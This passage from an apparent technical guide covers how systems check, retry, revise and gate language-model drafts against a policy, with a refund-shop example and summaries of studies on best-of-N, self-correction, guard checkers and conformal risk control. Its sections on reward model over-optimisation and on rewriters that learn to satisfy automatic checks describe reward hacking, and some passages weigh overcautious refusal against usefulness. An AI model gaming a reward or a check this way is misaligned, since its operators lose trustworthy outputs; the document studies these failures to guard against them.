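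Later work gives operators better ways to estimate the ceiling. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, paired 12 models as writers with the same 12 as checkers and allowed up to ten attempts. They could predict the benefit of retrying from a single round of verdicts by subtracting the writer's ordinary accuracy from the share of accepted answers that were right. An operator can make this estimate from labelled drafts without running any retries. In their wider comparison of 37 models, the benefit was smallest when a model checked its own answers and largest when the checker came from a different model family.

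Iyengar replies to Stroebl and colleagues more directly. His method uses a labelled pilot, typically 32 drafts per task, to choose the number of drafts, the model and the strictness of the checker together. On unseen tasks it came within 0.8 percentage points of the best choice in hindsight, whereas every fixed rule he tried lost at least 2.5 points in at least one case. For instance, when the model had only one attempt at fixing a real software bug, a checker that rejected low-scoring fixes cut the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%. His method used no checker for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more.

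That advice doesn't suit the refund shop, because Iyengar counts a withheld answer as no better than a wrong one. The shop can pass a rejected draft to its staff, so it may well want a strict checker even for a single draft.

Iyengar also found that the tests accepted a larger share of wrong programs from stronger models, rising from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues, who compared weak and strong models only on programs that passed. A stronger model writes so many more right programs that its accepted ones are still more reliable. An operator who upgrades the drafting model should therefore measure f again. With a reward model, resetting the cut-off for the new model may be enough. In Iyengar's comparison of two Llama models, the stronger one's wrong answers passed a fixed cut-off more often with 16 of 19 reward models.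 The pattern disappeared when he set the cut-off separately for each Llama model, so that it accepted 90% of that model's right answers.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Best-of-N takes the highest-scoring draft, while retrying takes any draft that passes, so their accuracy has different limits. As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct drafts among those with the very highest scores. More drafts help if most of those top-scoring drafts are correct, but make the result worse if they exploit a weakness in the reward model.

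Suppose one draft in 1,000 is wrong but scores higher than any correct draft, perhaps because the reward model overvalues long apologies. Best-of-N will pick such a draft whenever the pool contains one. The chance of that is 1.6% with 16 drafts, 33% with 400 and 63% with 1,000.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect, using a separate "gold" reward model in place of costly human ratings. For best-of-N, the gold score followed the curve

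R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d measures how far selection moves the answers from the model's usual ones, with d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N. The gold score rises until d reaches α/(2β) and then falls, even while the reward model's own score keeps rising. Since d is about 1.4 for 16 drafts, 1.9 for 100 and 2.4 for 1,000, it takes many extra drafts to move far along the curve.

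Current methods limit the damage from reward model errors but don't fix the model itself. Scoring each draft with several reward models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, according to earlier results cited in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026). That paper instead proposes pessimism, which lowers the scores of drafts unlike those the system usually sees, because the reward model is least reliable on them. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) uses soft best-of-N, which picks a draft at random but favours high scores, with a setting that controls how strongly it favours them.

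For most operators, the simplest protection is a modest N, which they can choose by comparing the selected drafts with human labels as N increases. They can't use the reward model's score to choose N, because the highest score in the pool never falls as drafts are added.

### Combining reward with policy

The draft with the highest reward may break the policy. The system can filter, which means discarding every draft that violates a clause and keeping the best of the rest. Or it can subtract a penalty from the reward and choose the draft with the highest

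reward − w × violation

where the violation is 1 if the draft breaks a clause and 0 if it doesn't, and w is a weight that the operator sets. Suppose the model writes three drafts for the kettle customer, the reward model scores them from 0 to 1, and w is 0.2:

| Draft | Reward | Violation | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 to the original card, with a short message | 0.70 | 0 | 0.70 |
| $60 to her new debit card, with a friendly message | 0.95 | 1 | 0.75 |
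| $6 to the original card | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |

The weighted sum picks the second draft, which the fourth clause forbids. A filter removes that draft and picks the first.

Raising w to 0.3 would fix this case, but a forbidden draft could still win on another request with a wider gap between the rewards. If rewards fall between 0 and 1, a weight above 1 would prevent a forbidden draft from ever beating a permitted one. But many reward models have no upper limit on their scores, so no fixed weight is certain to be large enough. If all three drafts broke the policy, selecting by the sum would still return one of them. The filter returns nothing when every draft breaks a clause, and the system can then revise, refuse or hand the request over.

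Weights are better suited to preferences. If the shop prefers short messages but accepts long ones, a small penalty for length still allows a much more helpful long message to be selected. The operator has to decide for each clause whether any reward could justify breaking it, and none could for a clause about where the money goes.

When a filter misses some violations, ranking the accepted drafts by reward can make those violations more likely to be released. Suppose 20% of drafts send the money to the wrong card and the filter misses a tenth of those, so 2% of all drafts are violations that get through. If the system releases the first accepted draft, about 2.6% of its releases break the clause (with t at 95%). If it draws 16 drafts and ranks the accepted ones by reward, there is a 28% chance that at least one of them is a missed violation. A reward model that gives higher scores to drafts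 that do what the customer asks would tend to rank that draft first. In the worst case, where a missed violation ranks first whenever there is one, selection raises the violation rate more than tenfold.

This is another reason to check card numbers with code. When a clause needs a judging model, the system can keep N small and send the winning draft to a different checker before release. It can also save work by ranking the drafts first, then checking them against the policy from the highest-ranked down until one passes. This selects the same draft as filtering them all before ranking.

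Filtering drafts can also improve selection by reward. *T1* (2025) uses a tool, such as a program that redoes a calculation, to discard wrong solutions before a reward model ranks the rest. The paper proves, for a simplified case with two equally likely answers, that discarding more of the wrong solutions always makes best-of-N more likely to choose a correct one.

### A claimed guarantee of safety

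Some methods apply the policy while the model writes and claim a mathematical guarantee for the result. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, present InferenceGuard, which gives each answer a safety budget. A cost function assigns a safety cost to each new piece of text, and the system tracks the remaining budget z:

z_next = (z − safety cost) / γ

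The discount factor γ sets how much later costs count. When γ is 1, the system subtracts each cost in full, so an answer with a starting budget of 1 and costs of 0.4 and 0.7 ends at −0.1.

Once the budget reaches zero, the method treats the answer as infinitely bad at its task. This works like a filter, since no amount of helpfulness can make up for the violation. Ji and colleagues reject the usual weighted penalty partly because the weight is hard to set. A small network, the critic, uses the language model's internal state to predict how an unfinished answer will turn out, and a search keeps the most promising continuations.

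"Almost surely" means with probability one. The proof assumes that safety costs are never negative, so good text later in the answer can't offset an earlier violation. It also assumes that some way of writing answers has a finite expected cost, which means that staying within the budget must be possible. Most importantly, the guarantee covers only safety as measured by the cost function. Ji and colleagues used language models as that function in their experiments, so harmful text that the model misses doesn't count against the budget.

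The working system also departs from the theory by replacing the infinite cost with a large number, which needs a separate justification in the proof, and by relying on a trained critic and a limited search. Despite the guarantee, only 91.04% of answers were safe in tests with Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training. With Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had some safety training, 100% were safe.

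## Revising a draft that fails the check

A rejected draft is often nearly right. In the kettle case only the card was wrong, so starting again would discard a correct amount and a good message. Revision works well when the model is told accurately what failed, and much less well when it has to find the fault itself.

### The revision loop

Feedback can be more or less specific. For the kettle refund, the shop's system could send back any of these:

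| Feedback | Example |
|---|---|
| Bare rejection | The draft failed a check |
| Violated clause | Money goes back only to the original payment method |
| Offending part | The destination card in the payment call |
| Corrective action | Replace the destination with the card in the order record |

Specific feedback leaves the model less to work out, but the checker needs more information to produce it. Code that compares two card numbers can supply the right one, just as AgentGuardUtil returns the exact calls that close the car's windows. A judging model may point to the wrong passage, which can be worse than giving no hint. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors without a hint, but only 15.5% when given its own guess about where the error was.

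The model that wrote the draft can revise it, or the system can use a separate rewriter, as PolicyMem does. If a draft breaks several clauses, the rewriter can fix them together or one at a time. AgentToolkit's *Policy Guard*, a software component for repairing answers, offers both options. It can also sample several rewrites and keep the one with the fewest detected violations, which worked best in its developers' tests. When each request contained ten instructions, this method raised the share of instructions that Llama 3.1 70B followed from 66% to 70%. The share would have reached 75% if a perfect detector had chosen among the rewrites, so detection errors prevented about half of the possible gain.

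The system should then run every check on the whole new draft, including the checks that the old one passed. The new draft can reasonably count as progress if it breaks fewer clauses, breaks no new ones and scores no lower on the task reward. Otherwise, the system should go back to the earlier version. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) supports this rule with results from two small Qwen3 models. After one round, accepting a revision only if its score rose gave better results than always accepting it. The first round also produced most of the improvement.

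*CyberCorrect* (2026) gives a fuller set of stopping rules. Its loop ends when the error score stops improving, when the answer matches the one from two rounds earlier, or after three rounds. If a revision makes the error score clearly worse, the system restores the previous version. The shop could probably stop after two rounds, because if a draft still has the wrong card after the model has received the right number, the fault is probably in the order record or the check.

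### The dispute over self-correction

In *Self-Refine* (2023), one model writes an answer, then criticises and rewrites it until it meets some condition. The method needs no training or outside information. Its examples include making a chat reply more engaging and a program more efficient.

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that models reasoned worse when they reviewed and revised their own answers without outside feedback. After two rounds of revision, GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and GPT-3.5's accuracy on commonsense questions fell from 75.8% to 41.8%. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model never revised an answer that was already right.

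Huang and colleagues attributed *Self-Refine*'s gain on a constrained-writing task to its first prompt, which left out requirements that appeared later in the feedback prompt. When they put those requirements in the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and adding the revision loop lowered the score to 75.1. An operator should therefore include the relevant clauses in the first prompt before measuring what a loop adds.

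*Large Language Models have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability* (2024) replied that self-correction does work if the prompt is neutral and the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is zero. The evidence is limited because it covers four models, has no error bars, and relies on one dataset for much of the analysis.

Reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, often seem to catch their own mistakes. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) planted errors in models' reasoning, and DeepSeek-R1's performance hardly dropped. But *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) reports a 40% drop in accuracy when a model's first step is wrong. Some of that drop may be due to question difficulty, since harder questions probably produce more wrong first steps.

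*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models revise a finished answer, which is closer to what a checking system needs. The test used 34 models and 1,000 problems in fields including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten items, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. The models revised their answers in two settings, one without feedback and one with feedback on which items they had failed.

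| Model | First answer | Fifth version, no feedback | Fifth version, with failed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| o3-mini | 19.5% | 18.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The models mostly had difficulty finding the faults. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% when it was given the whole checklist but not told which items it had failed. When models received only half of the items, they fixed the faults they had been told about but still struggled with the rest. The scores with feedback are somewhat inflated because the feedback came from the same checklist and judge used for grading. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may find more of their own faults.

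*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often catch an error when it appears to come from somebody else but miss it in their own output. A system that asks the drafting model to review its own work should therefore present the draft as someone else's text in a new call.

Outside feedback also seems to change which models benefit from revision. Without it, the strongest model in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a DeepSeek model with 94% accuracy, corrected only 16.7% of its errors, a smaller share than the weaker models did, probably because its few errors were the hard ones. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models had outside feedback because they wrote logic programs that a solver could run. Revising these programs raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%, and the stronger reasoning models gained more.

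### When revising does more harm than good

*Correction and Corruption* (2026) audits revision with two rates, the share of wrong answers it corrects and the share of right answers it spoils. Let p be the share of drafts that are right, k the share of right drafts that stay right after revision, and g the share of wrong drafts that become right. After one round, the share of right drafts is

p′ = p·k + (1 − p)·g

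If the rates stay the same, *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that repeated rounds approach

g / (1 − k + g)

wherever they start. Suppose revision keeps 95% of the refund assistant's right drafts and repairs 40% of its wrong ones. The limit is then about 89%. The assistant gets 90% right at the first attempt, so revising every draft makes it slightly worse. Of 1,000 drafts, one round would repair 40 and spoil 45.

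If the system revises only the 135 drafts that the checker in the earlier example rejects, it repairs 36 of the 90 bad ones and spoils about 2 of the 45 good ones. The same rewriter now fixes far more drafts than it spoils, because the checker prevents most of the good drafts from being revised. A model that decides for itself which answers to revise can lose this advantage. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models mistook their correct answers for wrong ones so often that repeated rounds of revision broke more answers than they fixed.

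### PolicyGuard: corrections drawn from the conversation

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) built *PolicyGuard*, a checker that reads the whole conversation and gives an agent instructions for its next step. It is separate from the document-review system of the same name, from Wen and colleagues' PolicyGuard-4B and from AgentToolkit's component.

Before any tool call that changes data, a second language model receives the call, the conversation, the policy and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met, then passes or blocks the call. If it blocks the call, it adds one to three sentences about the missing step. In the shop, it might tell the agent to ask the customer, before making the payment, whether she accepts a refund to her old card.

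On the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, Kang and colleagues compared this with ToolGuard, whose compiled checks return fixed error messages. The table gives the share of tasks on which the agent succeeded in all four trials.

| Agent | No checker | ToolGuard | *PolicyGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

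The checker used the same model as the agent in each case, so the gains didn't come from a stronger model. They also didn't come only from reviewing the calls. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own pending calls with the same policy and checklist, it reached 50%.

On tasks that required a change to the database, ToolGuard added 3.9 to 5.8 turns to the average conversation and *PolicyGuard* added 1.7 to 3.8. Kang and colleagues attribute the difference to ToolGuard's fixed messages, which lead agents to retry blindly. But *PolicyGuard* also uses the conversation to decide what to block, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from better messages.

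Most of the improvement came from requests that the agent should refuse. With *PolicyGuard*, all three agents handled all 24 of these correctly in every trial. On the 26 tasks that required a change, only Claude improved, from 13 to 15. GPT-5.4, the only agent tested on the retail and telecom tasks, gained one task out of 114 in each set. There is therefore only weak evidence that the messages help agents finish permitted work. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested an adapted version against manipulative customers, with similar results. Failures fell by 9.4 points on average, but a score that also counts success on matching legitimate requests rose by only 2.0 points and fell for two of the six agents.

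### RAIL Guard: rewriting compared with trying again

In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared revising a draft with discarding it and trying again. They collected 4,276 answers from four models on subjects such as law, health care and programming. A scoring system rated each answer from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions, including safety, privacy, reliability and transparency. They then put the 426 answers with an overall score below 7 through three methods, each with up to three rounds. GPT-5.2 separately rated the usefulness of the results from 1 to 5. The original answers averaged 4.70.

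| Method | Reached the threshold | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Same model tries again without feedback | 49.1% | 4.74 |
| Same model revises with feedback | 60.3% | 4.78 |
| Safety-tuned model rewrites with feedback | 96.9% | 3.65 |

The main comparison, 96.9% against 49.1%, changes both the feedback and the rewriter. Giving feedback to the original model added only 11 points. Having a safety-tuned model rewrite the answer added the other 37 but cut usefulness by 22%.

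More than 80% of all 4,276 answers failed on transparency, accountability and inclusivity. Verma and colleagues consider this a general property of how language models write, but it may equally mean that the criteria don't suit the tasks, since 175 of the 426 failing answers were code. When they counted only the other five dimensions, trying again succeeded 79.8% of the time and revision by the same model 86.6%, so the benefit of feedback shrank to about 7 percentage points.

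The system that gave the feedback also judged whether the revision had succeeded, and no human raters checked its scores. The three authors work at Responsible AI Labs, which publishes the software as open source. Their results are fairly convincing evidence that a rewriter can learn from a scorer's comments how to raise its scores, but weaker evidence that the rewritten answers are better.

Revision added little for agents' tool calls. Checking calls before they ran cut the share of runs with an unsafe action from 10.6% to 7.7%. Letting the agent revise its plan lowered the share to 7.1%, a further drop that could easily be chance. None of the 31 revised plans replaced one unsafe call with another.

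### How revisions go wrong

A revision can fix one fault and add another. The refund assistant might correct the card but also rewrite its message to promise the money by tomorrow, which the shop can't guarantee. Of the 169 answers that still failed after Verma and colleagues' same-model revision, 21 were worse than the originals. Asking for the smallest edit reduces the risk. *CyberCorrect* asks for minimal edits to fix minor errors and regenerates the reasoning from the faulty step onwards only for severe ones.

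Two checks can also send a draft back and forth. Suppose one of the shop's checks requires the message to identify the card that will receive the money, and another rejects any card details. The model adds the last four digits, removes them after failing the second check, then adds them again after failing the first. If the model receives both failures together, it may find wording that satisfies both checks, such as "the card you paid with". If no such wording exists, someone has to change one of the clauses. *CyberCorrect* breaks a cycle by choosing the version with the lowest error score, which is reasonable for a mathematics answer. The shop should not send a refund on that basis, because even the best version in the cycle breaks a clause.

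The hardest fault to notice is a revision that passes every check but no longer answers the customer. "We have received your message and will look into it" breaks none of the shop's rules, but it doesn't refund the kettle. A loop that measures only violations rewards this kind of answer, and Verma and colleagues' safety-tuned rewriter shows how much usefulness can be lost. The system should run the task-reward check again after each revision. The operator should also have people compare some originals with their revisions, because the rewriter may have learned to satisfy the automatic checks.

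### Text that changes after approval

A system might also shorten a draft, translate it or adjust its tone after approving it, then publish the result under the old approval. The fingerprints in Alpay and Alpay's system prevent this. Each approval also carries identifiers for the request and for the goal and constraints of the answer, and it becomes invalid if any of them changes.

Because the approval doesn't cover the evidence, the system released the 65 answers whose evidence had changed. The part of the system that restores earlier approved answers compared evidence versions and refused all 65. Alpay and Alpay then built a research version that also compared the evidence before publishing, and it refused them too. The shop should tie each approval to the current order record and policy version. That way, if a member of staff refunds the kettle by hand while the assistant's payment is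 waiting, the approval lapses and the customer doesn't get $60 twice.

When a later edit changes an approved answer, the system can check the new text and fall back on the old one if it fails. This sounds safe, but its effect depends on the checker. Let N be the number of approved answers. Compared with always keeping the approved original,

change in error rate = (harmful replacements − corrections) / N

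where a harmful replacement swaps a right answer for a wrong one that the checker accepts, and a correction does the reverse.

Alpay and Alpay measured this on 100 questions whose answers appear in a supplied passage. A 3-billion-parameter model answered each question, and a 14-billion-parameter model then revised the answer. Their production checker, the one that had let through most of the unsupported answers in their other test, approved 65 of the first answers. The second model changed 28 of those. They compared five ways of handling the changes:

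| Rule | Published | Wrong among those published |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the revision under the old approval | 65 | 36.9% |
| Publish only if the text is unchanged | 37 | 5.4% |
| Always keep the approved original | 65 | 18.5% |
| Check the revision and withhold it if it fails | 53 | 26.4% |
| Check the revision and restore the original if it fails | 65 | 27.7% |

Checking with a fallback introduced nine errors and corrected three, so the error rate rose by 6/65, or 9.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from −1.7 to 19.6 points, which includes zero, so the experiment doesn't establish that the rule does harm in general. The error rate fell to 23.1% after one further round of revision, then rose to 27.7% after a second.

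Some of these errors were minor and counted only because the scoring required an exact match with a reference answer. One revision, for example, expanded a correct year into the full date and counted as wrong. Others were real mistakes, as when a model in a later round replaced the sculptor Bernini with Canova, who appears in the same passage, and the checker approved the change.

The revising model worked on every answer, whether or not the first one had passed, so the result is mainly a warning against polishing drafts that a weak checker has already approved. It is weaker evidence about repairing rejected drafts, where there is no approved version to lose. The revising model left 37 answers unchanged and 35 of them were right, so agreement between the two models was also informative. An operator can make the same comparison of corrections and harmful replacements by labelling both versions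 of each approved answer that its own system replaced. Until corrections clearly outnumber harmful replacements, the system should publish the approved original.

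## Deciding whether to release, refuse or hand over

When no revisions are left, the system has to use the checker's score to decide what to do with the output. A single cut-off at 50% would treat a wrong payment and an unnecessary refusal as equally bad, but for most operators one is worse than the other.

### The cost rule

Let q be the probability that the draft breaks the policy. Releasing a bad draft costs L, refusing a good one costs B, and a hand-over costs H whether the draft is good or bad. The expected costs are

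- release: q·L
- refuse: (1 − q)·B
- hand over: H

and the system should choose the lowest. Suppose the shop sets L at $100, B at $5 and H at $3, the price of a few minutes of staff time. Releasing costs less than handing over when 100q is below 3, so when q is below 3%. Handing over costs less than refusing when 3 is below 5(1 − q), so when q is below 40%.

| q | Release | Refuse | Hand over | Cheapest |
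|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.00 | $4.95 | $3.00 | Release |
| 10% | $10.00 | $4.50 | $3.00 | Hand over |
| 60% | $60.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | Refuse |

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) credits Chow (1970) and others with the theory behind the "reject option", which lets a classifier decline to answer when its probability of error is too high.

Handing over is worthwhile only if H is below L·B/(L + B), which is $4.76 here. If a backlog raises H to $5, the shop should release drafts with a risk below about 4.8% and refuse the rest. The cut-offs also depend on the amount at stake, so if the shop can lose at most $20 on a draft, it can release anything below 15%.

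The rule assumes that staff never make mistakes. If they miss one violation in ten, a hand-over costs 3 + 10q and is the cheapest choice only when q is between 3.3% and 13.3%. The rule also assumes that refusing a bad draft costs nothing. This is true if the kettle works and the shop owes the customer nothing, but if the shop owes her $60 and the draft names the wrong card, a refusal leaves her without her money. The shop should refuse only when the policy permits no answer that would give her what she wants, and hand the case to staff when the policy permits such an answer but the model failed to write it.

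### Turning a score into a probability

The 3% cut-off makes sense only if the checker is calibrated, so that about 3% of the drafts it scores at 3% are violations. If the true share is 10%, the shop expects to lose $3 on each of these drafts but loses $10 on average.

Many models are more confident than their accuracy justifies. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) tested nine guard models on 12 benchmarks and found them overconfident, with poor calibration when users tried to trick the model. Kotte found similar overconfidence in models that write answers. Their average confidence was between 74% and 97%, while their error rates ranged from 3% on a data-extraction task to 80% on a set of factual questions. These were fairly small open models from 2024 and 2025. Newer ones may be better calibrated, but an operator still has to test its own checker.

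To calibrate a checker, the operator has people label a sample of its own drafts and compares the labels with the scores. Temperature scaling then corrects the scores with a single number T. If z is the difference between the model's raw values for "yes" and "no", the corrected score is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T))

When z is 2, the original score is 0.88, and setting T to 2 lowers it to 0.73. The operator chooses the T that best fits the labels. An operator without labels can try contextual calibration, which uses an empty input to measure the model's bias towards one answer, then corrects for that bias. Temperature scaling never changes the order of the scores, so it can't help a checker that rates good drafts as more suspicious than bad ones.

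Violation rates near a cut-off as low as 3% take many labelled drafts to estimate reliably. If 3 of 100 drafts with the same score are violations, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.6% to 8.5%. With 30 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 2% to 4%. Most of the labelling should therefore go to drafts with scores close to a cut-off. The system should also account for the number of attempts when estimating q, because drafts that pass only after many retries are more often wrong.

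A calibrated checker can still be useless. If 10% of the shop's drafts are bad and the checker gives every draft a score of 10%, it is perfectly calibrated, but the shop will hand every draft to its staff. The checker lacks sharpness, the term Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) use in *When to Trust the Cheap Check* for having many scores close to 0 or 1.

Some operators prefer to limit false blocks directly. In *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) check each step of an automated computer task before it changes anything. They first run the checker in shadow mode, where it records scores but blocks nothing. They then choose the strictest cut-off that would have interrupted at most a set share of the successful runs.

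In their test, one checking model interrupted at most 8.4% of correct runs but let through 17 of 24 actions it should have blocked. Another let through 6 but interrupted between 9.4% and 25.0% of correct runs. Both used the same cut-off of 0.78, so an operator who changes the checking model should set the cut-off again.

### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets a cut-off without assuming that the score is a calibrated probability. The operator chooses a target for the released risk, and the method uses labelled drafts to find a cut-off that meets it. In Kotte's version, a program starts with the strictest cut-off and tries more lenient ones in turn. For each, it takes the share of bad drafts among the n labelled drafts that the cut-off would release, and adds a margin for chance. It stops when the total exceeds the target and uses the last cut-off that met the target.

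The simplest margin is

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the chance of failure that the operator accepts. With δ at 10% and 500 released drafts, the margin is 5.5 percentage points. To meet a target of 10%, no more than 4.5% of those drafts can be bad. A target of 1% would take about 15,000 labelled drafts even if none of them were bad. A different margin, which takes account of how much the results vary, would take about 700.

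The guarantee is that the released risk will be at or below the target in at least 90% of such calibrations, provided that the labelled drafts and the future ones are independent random samples of the same traffic. This risk is an average over all released drafts, so the shop could meet a 1% target overall while making errors on a fifth of its refunds over $200, if those refunds are rare. Some versions of the method have a weaker guarantee. In *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026), the guarantee holds only on average over the calibration samples the operator might have drawn, so a system calibrated on one unlucky sample can exceed the target.

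No method can meet a strict target with a weak drafting model unless it withholds many drafts. If a share μ of drafts is bad and the target is α, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of them, even with a perfect checker. Alpay and Alpay's simpler check withheld about 51% of answers to reach a released risk of 9.3%, while a perfect checker would have had to withhold only 27%. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target, and at strict targets the best of three methods could certify only 80 of them, mainly because the models made too many errors to begin with.

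The guarantee no longer holds when the traffic changes, but *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* gives an upper limit on the share of all requests that then end in a wrong released answer. Suppose the shop calibrates this share to 2%, then starts selling a new kind of product that accounts for 5% of requests. If the other requests stay the same, the share can rise to at most 7%.

Kotte tested larger changes by setting the cut-off on one dataset and using it on another. The risk among released outputs exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the cut-off after each result did not fix this, although it worked well when the data changed gradually. A separate monitor, which received the true result of every request, certified none of the 16, so it would have warned the operator.

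A policy change has the same effect because it changes which drafts are bad. If the shop cuts its return period from 30 days to 14, some drafts that people labelled good become violations. The shop has to relabel the drafts and set the cut-off again. Code can relabel drafts under a date rule in seconds, but people have to relabel them under clauses that need interpretation. The shop should also recalibrate after it replaces the drafting model or adds a round of revision, since either changes which drafts reach the checker.

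For agents, the target can be a rate of harmful actions. *CORA* (2026) uses this target for an agent that operates a phone and lets the user set the limit. The labels have to come from similar tasks and apps, which may be hard to arrange because people use their phones for so many things.

### When to pay for a stronger check

Kiyani and colleagues prove that if a weaker checker's score is calibrated, the best rule for when to run a stronger check has two cut-offs, as in the refund example. The system accepts drafts whose scores fall on one side of both cut-offs, rejects those on the other side and runs the stronger check on those in between.

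The Selective Strong Verification algorithm learns its cut-offs for accepting and rejecting answers while the system runs. The operator sets one limit on the share of wrong answers that the system accepts without a strong check, and another on the share of right answers that it rejects without one. When a strong check shows that an answer was wrong, the algorithm makes the acceptance cut-off much stricter if the cheap checker would have accepted the answer, and slightly more lenient otherwise. When the check shows that an answer was right, the algorithm adjusts the rejection cut-off in the same way.

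The algorithm also sends a small random sample of the clear cases to the strong check. Otherwise, if the weaker checker wrongly accepted nearly everything, there would be no evidence to correct it. The shop can do the same by having staff review a few refunds the system was ready to release and a few it was ready to refuse.

On small Sudoku puzzles, where the system checked each digit the model proposed, the algorithm gave these results:

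| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check every time | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Both error limits at 1% | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Both error limits at 5% | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Both error limits at 10% | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Cheap check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With limits of 1%, the system used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The reduction was smaller on the hardest problems in a mathematics benchmark, where the weak checks' scores were less decisive. On these problems, it solved 60% with 2 strong checks per problem, against 63.5% with 2.8.

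The algorithm comes with a proof that the error rates stay near their limits for any sequence of requests, but the bound is loose. With 1,000 wrong answers, a random sample of 10% and 90% confidence, an error rate could exceed its limit by more than 27 percentage points and still be within the bound. In the experiments, the error rates settled much closer to their targets than the proof guarantees. The analysis also assumes that the strong check is always right, but a tired member of staff will sometimes make mistakes.

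*Belief-Guided Inference Control for Large Language Model Services via Verifiable Observations* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is about a system with a limited budget for stronger checks or models. A weaker model answers first, and the paper's method, VEROIC, collects signals about the answer, including whether it has the right format, whether repeated answers agree and how a small verifier rates it. VEROIC combines these signals into a belief, the probability that the answer is reliable.

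Suppose the belief starts at 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. If the signals are six times as likely to come with an unreliable answer as with a reliable one, the odds fall to 9 to 6 and the belief to 60%. A trained controller uses the belief to decide whether to return the answer or use part of the budget on a larger model. The belief carries over from one request to the next, so a series of answers that seem unreliable makes the controller more likely to use the larger model.

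With Llama 3.1 8B as the smaller model and the 70B version as the larger one, VEROIC answered 92.4% of a set of school mathematics questions correctly. Choosing at random when to use the larger model reached 88.9% on the same budget. A simpler trained predictor of errors reached 91.2%, which is most of the gain over random choice. Across all seven benchmarks, VEROIC beat that predictor by only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points with these models. Its probabilities were slightly better calibrated, with an average error of 4.8 points on the mathematics questions, compared with 5.8 for the predictor.

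The test gives little evidence that carrying the belief over from one question to the next helps. The benchmark questions came in random order, so each one reveals little about the one after it, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test a live service. An operator should probably start with a calibrated predictor and two cut-offs, and consider a method like VEROIC only if errors come in runs.

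### Alternatives to a full refusal

The system can often do something more useful than refuse outright:

| Response | Example from the refund shop |
|---|---|
| Full refusal | The kettle works and the 30 days are over, so there is no refund |
| Partial answer | Refund the faulty kettle but not the working toaster from the same order |
| Safe alternative | Explain how to have the kettle repaired |
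| Question back | Ask whether the kettle has stopped working |
| Another model | Have a stronger model write the reply |

Asking the customer a question is best when one missing fact decides the case. If she requests a refund after ten weeks without giving a reason, q may be near 50%, and her answer when asked for the reason will move it close to 0% or 100%. A partial answer or an alternative is a new draft, so it has to pass all the checks.

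OpenAI trains its models to use some of these responses. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that refusal training teaches a model to judge the user's apparent intent instead of how dangerous the answer would be. They asked o3, an older OpenAI model, for the electrical details of igniting a firework material at a distance. It answered a neutrally worded request in full but refused a blunter request for the same information.

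GPT-5 learned to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal with a brief reason and alternatives. OpenAI calls this approach safe completion. During training, the reward for each answer was

reward = helpfulness × safety

with both scores between 0 and 1. A dangerous answer with a safety score of 0 earns nothing, however helpful it is. A refusal that suggests a good alternative earns more than a bare refusal, because it scores higher on helpfulness.

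An operator could rank drafts with the same product, but a forbidden draft can then rank above a compliant one, as it can with a weighted penalty. For example, a very helpful draft with a mild violation scores 0.6 (1.0 × 0.6), while a compliant draft that is half as helpful scores 0.5 (0.5 × 1.0).

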